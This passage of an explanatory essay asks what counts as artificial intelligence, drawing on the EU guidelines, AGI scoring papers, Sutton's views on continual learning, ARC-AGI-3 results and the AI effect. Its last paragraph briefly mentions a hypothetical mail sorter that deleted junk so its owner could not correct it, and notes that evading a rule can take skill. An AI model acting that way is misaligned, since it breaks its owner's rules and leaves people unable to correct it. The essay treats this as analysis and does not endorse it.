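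Under the guidelines, a spam filter that learned from emails labelled by people is AI, and so is an early medical expert system, which draws conclusions from rules that doctors supplied. A spreadsheet is not, and neither is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The guidelines also discuss "classical heuristics" under the heading of systems outside the definition, giving the example of a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data.

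These examples are hard to reconcile. The guidelines elsewhere list search methods among the techniques of AI, and a chess program that looks ahead uses one. They also suggest that a system may fall outside the definition if it merely speeds up established methods such as logistic regression, although developers have long used logistic regression to build spam filters.

The Commission published the first version of its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025 (SCL, *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025), and the final text is dated 29 July. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the February version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The final text is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the definition means. The July 2026 amendment's new definition of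 a safety component affects which AI systems count as high-risk, not what counts as AI.

A lawyer could argue either way about whether the mail sorter that uses three words counts as artificial intelligence. It learns from letters its owner has sorted, like the spam filter in the guidelines. But a person chose its words and starting points, and the guidelines exclude programs that perform no better than a basic statistical rule.

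### Five programs compared

The table below applies these definitions to five programs. The thermostat learns when to start heating by moving the time a minute earlier or later each day. Samuel's player revises its scoring formula as it plays checkers. The chess engine uses a scoring formula that people wrote. The language model has frozen weights and no stored notes. The agent uses the same model but edits its own memory. The entries are judgements, because most of the definitions allow for degrees.

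| Definition | Thermostat | Samuel's player | Chess engine | Frozen language model | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search (Newell and Simon) | No | Yes | Yes | Disputable | Yes, if it tries alternatives |
| Achieving goals (McCarthy) | Barely | Yes, in checkers | Yes, in chess | Yes | Yes |
| Reward in all environments (the formula for Υ) | Very low | Low | Very low | Probably much higher | Higher still, if its notes help |
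| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Very low | Low | None | Some, within a prompt | More, if lessons carry over |
| Adapting with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | Barely | Partly, in one game | No | Only within a prompt | Closest of the five |
| OECD | Arguable | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| EU, with the 2025 guidelines | Probably not | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The language model's first entry is debatable because the model normally produces text one token at a time without comparing complete answers, although it can consider alternatives in its written reasoning.

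A modern chess engine plays its game far better than Samuel's program ever played checkers, but Samuel's program better fits definitions of AI that count learning. More heuristic skill therefore doesn't always bring a program closer to being called artificial intelligence. None of the definitions sets a number of rules or bits at which AI begins. The legal definitions must classify a system as AI or not, but they do so by how it gets its outputs rather than by how much it contains.

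### Does an intelligent system have to keep learning?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations.

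In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, the interviewer lays out the case that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get, so developers will need a new design. On this view, an agent that could learn on the job would need no separate training phase, just as people and animals need none. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a stake in whether this is right. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind one of their algorithms. If he is right, those ideas would remove one of the main obstacles to retention, but he would have to show that they work in systems as large as today's language models.

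*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* agrees that continual learning matters but replies that the system as a whole can learn, so the language model could stay frozen while the notes around it change. This is sound in principle, because a fixed interpreter with a changing table can do whatever a self-modifying program can. In practice, how well the system learns depends on how well it keeps its notes, as the comparison of Hippo with two other memory systems showed.

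The lack of lasting memory also lowers the scores in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities drawn from a well-established theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got zero for storing long-term memories, which they would need to summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before, for example.

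Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap "amnesia". They treat long prompts and searches of stored documents as workarounds that can make a system seem more general than it is. An agent that writes down a shopping list and finds it the next day would answer one of their sample questions correctly, so the result depends partly on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its scaffold. GPT-5 is no longer the latest model, so its score describes the state of the art in 2025.

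Other researchers soon proposed different ways to combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 50, 25 and 0 in four kinds of working memory, which gives an ordinary average of 43.8 but only 1.9 on this measure. A strict geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation presumably replaced the zero with a tiny positive number.

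Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all ten abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn over time, while one that stores nothing can't build on its experience. This implies that memory storage should count for more, yet his illustrative weights, which he based mainly on human test data, give it only 7 points. Under those weights, GPT-5's missing memory would count for less, and its total would rise from 57 to about 64.

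Human amnesia also suggests that intelligence does not require lasting new memories. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He had learned much before the operation, as a language model does before its release, and he could still reason about what was in front of him.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can learn during a task by giving them unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games avoid the cultural knowledge models usually rely on, and that a player must carry what it learned on one level to the next. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

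By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard scaffold. It scored 99.9 percent with another scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the prompt, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

These scores are evidence against the view that a language model can't learn on the job at all, since the test doesn't retrain the model between levels. The 37-point difference between the scaffolds also supports the idea that learning can be a property of the whole system. But a game is short, so the results don't show that a system could build on its lessons for years, as a person does in a career. Sutton is asking for something closer to that long-term learning.

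Learning after deployment is a poor requirement for AI in general, because it would exclude both Deep Blue and a frozen language model that writes good software. It makes more sense as a requirement for AGI, at least if an AGI is supposed to do any job that a well-educated adult can learn.

### When people withdraw the name

People often stop calling a method AI once they understand it, a habit known as the AI effect. Turing observed in a 1948 report that whether we regard an object as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as well as on the object's properties. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many people dismissed its play as brute calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI systems master new tasks.

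The EU guidelines give this habit a legal form by suggesting that long-established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing. A method could then stop being called artificial intelligence partly because it had worked well for many years.

It is sometimes reasonable to stop calling a program artificial intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist so well that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block explains that the program looked for key words and ranked them by importance. If someone wrote that their father was afraid of everybody, it would ask what else came to mind about their father. Anyone who knows this can predict that the program will fail as soon as a conversation requires it to understand the answer.

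A program should not lose the name artificial intelligence merely because it turns out to be mechanical, since every program is. An explanation of how a program works should count against it only if it shows that the program can do less than it seemed to. Samuel published the details of his checkers player, and this gave no reason to expect it to play worse.

### Does stability belong in the definition?

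Reynolds thinks stability is part of general intelligence. He imagines a model that scores 70 percent on reasoning problems, then 30 percent on similar problems a day later, and asks which score should count. He compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of traits because mechanisms such as reproduction hold the cluster together. A generally intelligent system would likewise need mechanisms that keep its abilities together under stress.

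He proposes three measures of such stability. They track whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths when conditions change, whether it remembers what it was taught without outside help, and whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can correct itself. To measure the pattern of strengths, he takes the correlation $r$ between the system's ten scores before and after a change in conditions, and converts it to

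$$\frac{1 + r}{2}.$$

In the simplest case, with one change in conditions, a system whose scores all halved would still have an $r$ of 1 and count as perfectly stable. The measure can show whether reasoning is still stronger than memory, for example, but not whether the system still reasons well.

Of the four senses of stability, retention most deserves a place in the definition. A system that loses an old skill whenever it learns a new one will never have a wide range of skills. But a definition based on performance over time, such as Legg and Hutter's formula, already accounts for retention, because an agent that forgets something useful earns less reward.

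The case for requiring bounded behaviour and convergence for intelligence is weaker. A thermostat with fixed settings is stable in both senses without being intelligent, while Samuel's program learned surprisingly fast when it was still erratic. An agent in a changing world may do better if it never converges. Block makes the related point that beings who become senile when their memories fill up after two hundred years can still be intelligent until then.

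Whether a program preserves its constraints matters a great deal for safety, but it is a poor test of intelligence, because finding a way around a rule can take more ability than following it. The mail sorter that deleted junk so that its owner could not correct it broke the owner's rule, but was no less capable for doing so.
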